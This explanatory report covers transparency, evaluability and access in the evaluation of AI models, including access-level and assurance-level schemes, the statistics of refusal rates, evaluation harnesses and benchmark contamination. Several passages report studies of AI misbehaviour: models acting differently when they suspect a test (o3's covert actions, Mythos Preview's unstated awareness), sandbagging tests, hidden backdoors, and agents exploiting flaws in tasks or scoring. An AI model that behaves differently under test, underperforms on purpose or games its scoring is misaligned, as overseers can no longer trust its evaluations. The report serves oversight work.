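# Transparency, evaluability and access in the evaluation and oversight of AI

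## What transparency, evaluability and access mean

AI evaluation means testing AI systems and examining the companies that build them to find out what the systems can do, how they fail and whether the companies' claims about them are true. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release and publish some of the results. Regulators, customers and everyone else then have to decide how much to believe, which depends on transparency, evaluability and access.

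Transparency means publishing information about an AI system, its developer's practices, or how an evaluation was carried out. Evaluability is how far others can test a system and the claims people make about it. Access is what an evaluator may use: the model, information about it, the developer's staff and records, and time. Any of the three can exist without the other two.

### A claim of 99%

Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Transparency means publishing that figure and the method behind it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to publish at least the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest.

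Readers need to know how many requests a refusal rate is based on. If the developer sent 100 requests and the model refused 99, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions) runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%, so the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20. With 990 refusals out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 98.2% to 99.5%. Readers also need to know whether the tester made each request once or in hundreds of different wordings. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 wordings would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones and a person learns from each refusal. Still, a figure for single attempts is a poor guide to what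 a persistent attacker can get.

Even if all of this were public, the claim could still be impossible to refute if it did not specify which version of the model it describes and what counts as refusing. Developers update their models often, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of model testing, warns that small changes, including further training by a customer, can override built-in safety features. Refusals need a definition because a reply may open with an apology and then give half the recipe. Testers often use a second language model to classify replies, but it can make systematic errors, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that people spot-check its classifications. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), adds that evaluators should decide before the test which result would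 be a cause for concern.

A developer makes a claim evaluable by preparing it so that a test could prove it wrong. Suppose the claim is that a model refuses requests for help building a weapon. The developer names one model version, defines "refuse" (for example, as giving no usable step towards the weapon), and keeps the requests, replies and scores. Without that preparation, the developer can dismiss any bad result by saying that the tester used another version or counted refusals differently.

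Access lets an outsider run the test. Once the chatbot is on sale, an ordinary account may be enough for part of it. An evaluator needs more access to test the model before release, or to find out why it refuses or whether training has only hidden the dangerous knowledge. How much more is a technical question with its own literature.

### Why none of them replaces another

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on transparency alone, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and many of the rest take an expert to interpret. Public information also rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. A reader of the 99% claim therefore still has to trust the developer, even if the method section is long and looks honest.

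Access cannot recover records that nobody made. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model at random so that it could compare results with and without the model. It also logs every case in which a doctor overrules the model and monitors for drift. Hospital B let its doctors use the model when they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. An inspector with full access to Hospital B would still have almost nothing to check. Access can also fail to inform the public, because a contract can keep the evaluator's findings private. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

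Outsiders can learn a lot about a system with little help from its developer, as the case of COMPAS shows. US courts use this commercial tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, blame the secrecy for the controversy that followed. This is only partly convincing, because much of the dispute was over what "fair" should mean for a risk score, and publishing the formula would not have settled that. The term lacked an agreed definition, which is the same problem as leaving "refuse" undefined.

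### Evaluability, auditability and reviewability

"Evaluability" is not a settled term. Srivastava and Sah use it for a system's capability to generate, maintain and renew enough evidence for confident decisions about running the system and paying for it. They list six properties that the evidence needs, among them observability (someone can see the outcomes that matter) and temporal validity (the evidence is still current). In their notation D is a decision, such as deploying a model, E is the evidence at hand, and Conf(D | E) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports the decision. An organisation should act only if

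Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where the threshold τ(D) rises with the stakes. Below the threshold, the organisation has what they call an evaluability gap. They prescribe no single way to compute Conf, so the formula is a way of asking the right question and cannot rank two developers. Their main concern is also the organisation that uses an AI system and must satisfy itself. The 99% claim is one that a developer makes to strangers.

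Much of the literature uses the term "auditability" instead. Verma and colleagues define it as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Their notion combines independent assessment with "reviewability", a term they take from Cobbe and others (2021), which means rigorous documentation and access to logs of the context in which the system ran, so that legal compliance can be checked. They distinguish auditability from transparency and from explainability (making a system's workings understandable to people), because an auditor can check a system whose inner workings nobody can explain if the data, logs and documents are available.

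In the 99% example, reviewability would mean keeping the requests, replies and version numbers. Auditability would also require a standard to compare them against, perhaps a legal limit or the company's own safety policy. Evaluability is a looser term that fits better here, because most claims developers make about their models have no agreed standard behind them, though one can still ask whether they are false.

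### Benchmarks, pre-release evaluations and audits

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the terms for the tests themselves, "evaluation" and "audit", are also contested, and that different communities define them differently. Three activities recur often enough to need describing.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The 99% figure would typically come from a benchmark. A pre-release evaluation is any testing done before the public can use a model. It may include benchmarks, and it often includes red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. An audit is broader, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the 99% claim would want to know whether the developer released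 the version it had tested, who approved the release, and what happened to the remaining 1%.

### Who evaluates, and how independently

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, set out who takes part in evaluation and what each can see. Developers see the most: user data, internal attack tests, commercial figures. Regulators see public leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents, but cannot observe a model's capabilities directly. Customers fall back on published scores for qualities they have no means of assessing themselves. (EU law and some US state laws now oblige developers to disclose or test certain things.)

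Several kinds of evaluator stand between developers and the public. Governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) states that third-party evaluators are crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Non-profits also evaluate models, including METR, which measures how well they carry out long tasks on their own, and commercial firms sell testing. Academics build many of the benchmarks, and journalists and advocacy groups investigate systems already in use.

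Developers want outside testing too, but with conditions. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, credits outside assessments with confirming safety claims and adding independence and expertise "where appropriate", a qualification that leaves developers discretion. The objection is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said in a talk recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

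Reviewers commonly speak of first-party evaluation (a company tests itself), second-party (a contractor does) and third-party (someone with no such tie). The labels are slippery. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), "third-party" covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face would include a colleague down the corridor. The stricter meaning is a person or body outside the developer. Bogen prefers to ask who controls the choice of systems and questions, who decides on publication, and whether the evaluator hopes for more work. She sorts evaluations by degree:

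| Independence | Typical evaluator | What the evaluator gains | What the evaluator lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer's own staff | The deepest technical access, candid colleagues, an early look at the product | Freedom to pursue awkward questions and publish bad results |
| Moderate | An outside body with a contract or agreement | Some internal documents and staff, sometimes unreleased models | Full distance, especially if it wants the next contract |
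| High | Journalists, academics, advocacy groups | Control over questions and findings | Internal information, and usually any chance to test before release |

The company under test usually grants the access that makes a test informative, and it attaches conditions. How restrictive they are depends on the contract. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired a firm, ORCAA, to examine its video-interview assessments, then required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the report. Readers could not tell how much the company had influenced the wording. Pymetrics worked with university researchers who published the contract, the protocol and the budget. The researchers received the money as a research grant before they delivered results, and the company had no right to edit findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised this arrangement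 for apparent conflicts of interest.

Government bodies don't automatically rank highest. Bogen placed the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in the moderate group, partly because the parties withheld the terms, citing "commercial sensitivities". She also reports that METR cautioned that its work with AI companies did not amount to meaningful oversight.

### Three tensions

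The US government described the access problem early. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, respondents named lack of access to system components as one of the main barriers. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a chapter of NTIA's resulting report, lists what independent evaluators may need: at least documentation, data, code and models, and often the surrounding software and information on how the company makes decisions. NTIA saw a role for government in arranging this access, but made it subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. Those protections were reasonable, but the hard part has been deciding how much they should restrict evaluators.

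Openness can cause harm. If a developer published every dangerous request in its test, along with the wordings that got past the model, it would show people how to misuse the model. It would also ruin the test, since later models might see the questions in training and score highly for that reason alone. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's answer is selective disclosure, which means publishing by default, withholding hazardous data, attack methods and part of the test set, and giving trusted bodies and the developer more detail than the public. Trade secrets are harder to handle. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have real ones, while Verma and colleagues point to research suggesting that some companies invoke them deliberately to keep auditors out. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because the evidence is in the material the company withholds.

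Thorough testing also takes more time than release schedules allow. Sending a model 1,000 dangerous requests in 200 wordings each produces 200,000 replies, and checking just 1% of them by hand means reading 2,000. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or approve a model early, and Bogen observes that competition reduces in-house testing to rushed exercises by understaffed teams. Testing after release gives testers more time, but harm can happen first. Brundage and colleagues also warn that even a careful result may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the French government's institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access to settle first which decision the test must inform.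 This is sensible advice, although following it means that some questions go untested.

An advantage of central control is that a single authority can compel developers to provide what other evaluators must negotiate for. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluation was voluntary and that access depended on company discretion. It argued that regulators need new powers, possibly including the power to block a release, and suggested that they keep some test material secret so that developers cannot train for it. But an authority with exclusive access can also keep its findings secret, and if its scoring method miscounts refusals, nobody else can notice. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility needed, and propose private auditors under a supervisory body that could withdraw their accreditation. Bogen points out that private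 auditors may soften a finding to win the next contract. Having several evaluators does not remove that incentive, but it gives a second tester some chance of catching the first one's mistake.

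## How much access an evaluator needs

Developers mostly settle access contract by contract, so two evaluators who both say they tested a model before release may have done very different things. One may have spent four days typing questions into an ordinary chat interface, while the other may have had a month, a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse requests, and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and grades access to the model, information about it and evaluation time separately.

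An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer). Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and some ability to train the model further. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals, including the ability to read and change the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text), use gradients (which show how a small change to the input or internals would affect the output), and train the model towards any goal.

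### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Access Level 1 (AL1) is an expanded form of black-box access. The evaluator gets versions of the model saved at several points in training, a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, the chain of thought, and a way to switch off the safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs). The developer also supplies the model's standing instructions, a list of topics excluded from the training data, and a description of its safeguards. The developer only has to make assertions about its own tests. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator at AL1 can find obvious dangerous abilities and obvious holes in the safeguards, and can often tell a model that refuses from one that doesn't know the answer. AL1 keeps the model's design fairly well hidden,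 but a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a real attack.

AL2 adds grey-box access. The evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further) on any data, change how it samples words, and see the next-word probabilities and the classifiers' responses. The developer also describes its internal test methods in detail. Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it, and a short round of fine-tuning may bring it back, so fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. AL2 also exposes more sensitive information. Researchers have used next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and an evaluator's methods for getting past the safeguards would help attackers if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach", because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks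 and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with any that remain.

AL3 gives an evaluator white-box access plus nearly everything the developer knows: a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act, and the prompts used in safety training. The evaluator can then look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and can check the developer's reported results against the original reports and transcripts. The security risk is severe, because someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights (the learned numbers that make it up). The evidence for AL3's benefits comes mostly from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3 on a closed model.

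The levels differ less in how much time they give evaluators. AL1 and AL2 both call for at least 20 business days and AL3 for more, yet evaluators at AL1 are also described as lacking time to design their own tests. Developers can mix levels, for instance by making up for a short test with next-word probabilities, which reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. But one kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, remain very hard to find from outside the model, even with the full training data.

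Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the EU code of practice's three standards of "appropriate" access, but this is their own interpretation. The AEF-1 standard (Stosz and others, 2025) sets a minimum instead of a series of levels. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and that METR staff contributed to it.

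AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough access to assess "the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues report that it recommends letting evaluators see the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where these are relevant. It also recommends fine-tuning access where customers can fine-tune the model, which is sensible because an evaluator should be able to do at least what a customer can. Tying access to the claim under test is the right approach, but it leaves evaluators and developers to argue over what is "sufficient". A standard from a network of evaluators also cannot oblige a developer to grant access, but evaluators could use it as a reason to decline work on worse terms.

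### Assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company can support. They define AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4 and stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, plus raw next-word scores; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the paperwork; any concealment |
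| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to several systems; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
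| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The two scales do not match, since AAL-1 includes raw next-word scores, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box. More importantly, an evaluator with deep access to one model learns little about the company that made it. An evaluator with AL3 access to a company's main chatbot could learn a great deal about it and never hear of an internal research model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when readers mistake a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. The same error occurs when a company tests one configuration and then gives the public version a new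 tool or a looser filter. Decision records and staff interviews help with these problems, unlike access to activations.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, so the later dates are best read as targets. AAL-4 is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

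### What 1,000 clean replies can prove

The case for going beyond black-box access is partly arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 queries at random from a chatbot's ordinary use and finds no dangerous reply. If the true rate of dangerous replies is p, the chance of 1,000 clean ones in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003.

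For a large number n of clean replies, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the test rules out rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. If the chatbot then answers 10 million queries, it could still give up to 30,000 dangerous replies. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean replies.

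An evaluator could run 3 million short questions in a little over eight hours at 100 queries a second, if the developer's rate limits allow it. If each question were instead a task that a model works on alone for an hour, 1,000 copies running in parallel would need about four months.

The calculation also rests on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The queries are independent draws from real use. If the evaluator really wrote 100 questions in ten near-identical wordings each, the evidence may be worth little more than 100 queries, for a bound of about 3 in 100.
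- The scoring catches every dangerous reply. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 1,000.
- The released model is the one that the evaluator tested, with the same tools and filters.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- Nobody is searching for the queries that fail, as an attacker would.

Internals could help with some of this. Suppose one prompt produces a particular dangerous reply once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With next-word probabilities, the evaluator can take that reply, made up of words w₁, w₂ and so on, and calculate its probability directly:

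P(reply | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × …

This takes a single pass through the model. It covers only one wording of the reply, so it understates the total risk from the prompt. The calculation is harder for models that reason before answering, because the reply depends on the reasoning. The evaluator also has to find the prompt, and can use gradients to guide that search and fine-tuning to find out whether the model has an ability at all.

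However, none of these methods gives a guarantee like 3/n. A search with full access disproves the claim that there are no dangerous replies if it finds one, but if it finds nothing, the search may have been a poor one.

### The case for white-box access

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher and co-author of both grading proposals above, argued with colleagues in 2024 that black-box access was not enough. Charnock and colleagues report that Casper's team found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and argued that white-box access gives evaluators many more methods. The team answered the security objection by arguing that evaluators can run many of these methods remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises.

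A newer argument for deeper access is based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. This undermines the assumption that test behaviour carries over to real use, and a larger sample does not fix that. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, the auditing institute to which Brundage belongs, makes this the main reason for giving evaluators access to a model's internals. Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models.

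Its clearest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions (roughly, concealed misbehaviour). When they removed reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 behaves in real use as it did without the speculation, an ordinary test would have understated the problem by almost half.

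Models can also recognise a test without writing that they have. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview, in which the rate of stated evaluation awareness was 0.8%. Methods that read the model's activations found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

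Apollo asks that evaluators get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the activations, the relevant tools, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. It also asks for access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can demonstrate that outside evaluators don't need it.

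Much of this list requires less than white-box access. Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought and the less restricted versions in AL1, and fine-tuning in AL2. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning text. An ordinary interface does not allow this, but such editing reveals no activations. Only the Anthropic results depend on the internals, and they are uncertain because a detector trained to recognise awareness of tests may partly be responding to something else, such as artificial phrasing. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would receive the access it recommends. That is a reason to check its argument, but the o3 figures are hard to dismiss.

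Evaluators can catch part of the problem by reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100%, which looked reassuring. But its chain of thought showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have missed this. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5.

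The parity rule is the most practical of Apollo's proposals, because if a developer has used a method on its own model, then evidently the method works there and the developer thought it worth the effort. But the rule doesn't help where the developer chose not to investigate.

### The minimum an audit needs

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, approach the question from the other end and ask how little access an audit can manage with. They wrote soon after Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, and one of their examples is software that helps employers choose whom to hire. They compare four things an auditor might see:

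- The training data, which shows how careful a company was but cannot settle whether its system discriminates, since the same data can produce a fair system or an unfair one.
- The training procedure, which helps an auditor diagnose faults but gives away the most trade secrets.
- The untrained model, or the system's structure before it has learned anything, which is roughly what Twitter released.
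- The trained model, which is the only one of the four that lets an auditor test how the system behaves.

They argue that black-box access to the trained model is often more than enough. They compare this to crash-testing a car, which does not require inspecting every component.

Queries alone can be enough to detect faults that happen often. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 matched applications from men and 1,000 from women, and the software shortlists 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The margin of error on that ten-point gap is only about four points, so the auditor has a clear finding without seeing any internals. The case for relying on queries is much weaker for a failure that happens once in a million uses. Cen and colleagues also suggest capping the number of queries, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. With a cap of 100,000, even an auditor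 who saw no failures could rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 100,000, which is too loose a bound for a failure that could kill people.

The Frontier Model Forum makes the industry's case for limited access. It wants assessments to be "fit-for-purpose" and to provide "only the minimum information necessary", with particular protection for training data and weights. The access needed depends on the type of assessment. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor needs a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts. An assessor using independent methods may need only a representative version of the model and existing documents, although a version with less safety training can help.

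The Forum's practical points are fair. Repeating a large set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, some tests depend on infrastructure a company cannot securely share, and few outside organisations have the skills. The Forum also expects assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before receiving any.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case where limited access did some good. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune it into a serious biological or cyber threat. It ran the fine-tuning itself and gave outside assessors several weeks to review the methods and results, reasoning that few organisations outside the large laboratories could run experiments of that size. The assessors' comments changed the final procedure, and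 OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this kind of review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

The main disagreement is over who has to justify the level of access. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are intended for the public or ready for production, and it provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it, so the evaluator has to argue for more. Apollo's parity rule instead requires the developer to justify giving less access. The parity rule seems better for claims about deception or rare catastrophic failures, because evaluators often can't say what they would find in a model's internals before seeing them. The industry's default is usually adequate for claims about average behaviour, such as a chatbot's refusal rate on ordinary requests.

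### Testing windows before release

Time has been the scarcest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though elsewhere they say one week. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had a week. The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and as of January 2026 no developer appeared to have given evaluators longer than that. A one-week window therefore falls short even of AL1, however open the developer is otherwise.

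With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly rely on public benchmarks and ready-made prompts. They usually lack the time to build tests for the particular model or to rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Extra documents don't help much, because evaluators don't have time to read them.

A rushed evaluation can overstate or understate what a model can do. In an evaluation cited by OpenAI, METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In a UK AISI test of cyberattack skills, raising the amount of text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the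 highest setting, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the danger.

Longer windows burden developers, whose staff have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. They may also delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add a problem that affects evaluators too. A developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that the version it releases differs from the one they tested. Freezing the model would prevent this but cause more delay. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less burdensome check at AAL-2, in which auditors develop a statistical signature of the audited model and use it to confirm that the deployed one matches.

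Evaluators can at least report how long they had with the model. The OpenAI playbook calls for reports to include the tokens, retries and running time of each test, but it doesn't call for the number of days the evaluator had with the model. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit opens with the length of the evaluation, three weeks, and the kind of access.

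## Open evaluation tools, public benchmarks and secret test sets

Two evaluators with the same access to the same model can report very different scores. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores differed because they came from different evaluation harnesses, the programs that put test questions to a model and score its answers.

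Evaluators can make such gaps easier to explain by publishing the harness, the questions and the model's answers, so that anyone can rerun the test. However, developers train models on text from the internet, which soon includes the published questions. Keeping questions secret avoids this, but then outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good.

### From question to score

To test a model on a multiple-choice question, a harness takes the question from a particular version of the dataset, inserts it into a template (often after a few worked examples) and sends it to the model with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It then extracts the model's answer. One harness might search the reply for a letter, another might instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, and a third might compare the probabilities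 of the full answers. A model that gives the right answer in a sentence instead of a letter could pass under one method and fail under another. Finally, the harness checks the answer against the key, averages the marks across questions and saves a log.

Well-known open harnesses include the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit group EleutherAI, Stanford's HELM and UK AISI's Inspect. Anyone can read their code to see which of these choices the developers made. All three were in wide use in 2026, but Batzner and colleagues found that they still saved results in incompatible formats, so comparing results across them could take weeks of sorting data.

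To fix this, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, created a shared format and public database called Every Eval Ever. It launched in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Converters translate logs from all three harnesses into the format. Each record covers who ran the test and whether they work for the developer, which model they tested and through which service, the settings, and what the score means. Readers need the score's meaning because 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. An optional second file holds item-level results (each prompt, reply and mark) and can also include every action taken by a model that uses tools.

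By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks. Its designers accepted incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded much of what people have published. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% name the service or software that ran the model. Of all individual results, 98% don't name that service or software. This matters because the same model can give different answers when different companies host it. According to the EvalEval Coalition's guide, a related project called Evaluation Cards treats each published score as a claim and displays what the evaluator left undocumented. This makes the project close to a public register of how evaluable each score is.

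### What a rerun can find

Batzner and colleagues tested how well published results hold up by rerunning three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and comparing the scores item by item. On one reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, all scored zero. The rerun produced actual replies, which scored low but above zero. Someone who saw only the official average would have concluded that Pythia couldn't reason, when the problem was how it had been run. On another test, the official run and the rerun followed the same procedure but used different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of scores agreed, as one would expect if the model's choice of words is partly random. Some smaller disagreements remained, and where nobody had recorded how the model was run, item-level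 results could reveal a discrepancy but not determine its cause.

Open records also show when two scores with the same name measure different things. Researchers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity on a text, which is roughly how many equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. If L is the sum of −ln(probability) over everything the model had to predict, then

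perplexity = e^(L/N),

where N is the length of the text. One common script counts the length in tokens, while the LM Evaluation Harness can count it in words. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same L gives 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. For OPT-6.7B it gives 10.86 and 12.29. So Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's by the first measure and 72% of it by the second. The reason is that Llama splits this text into more pieces (about 1.28 tokens per word, against 1.05 for OPT), and smaller pieces are easier to predict. Neither figure is wrong, but a paper that took one model's score from each source would be comparing nothing meaningful.

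The software matters even more for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. An agent's score depends on both the model and the program that runs it. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, switching to a different agent program reduced the cost for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

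Rerunning a benchmark can also confirm a developer's claims. To check its own setup for a coding benchmark, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, used an open framework to reproduce OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS staff also found several faults in the framework and contributed fixes. Such checks are expensive, so most published scores will never be rerun. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents or repeated runs.

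### Contamination and the SWE-bench audits

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training set. Developers can also optimise for a benchmark without training on its questions, for instance by choosing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

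The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, using tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then reported scores on it with nearly every major model release.

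By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used item-level results to find out why. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task did not, such as a function name that appears nowhere in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

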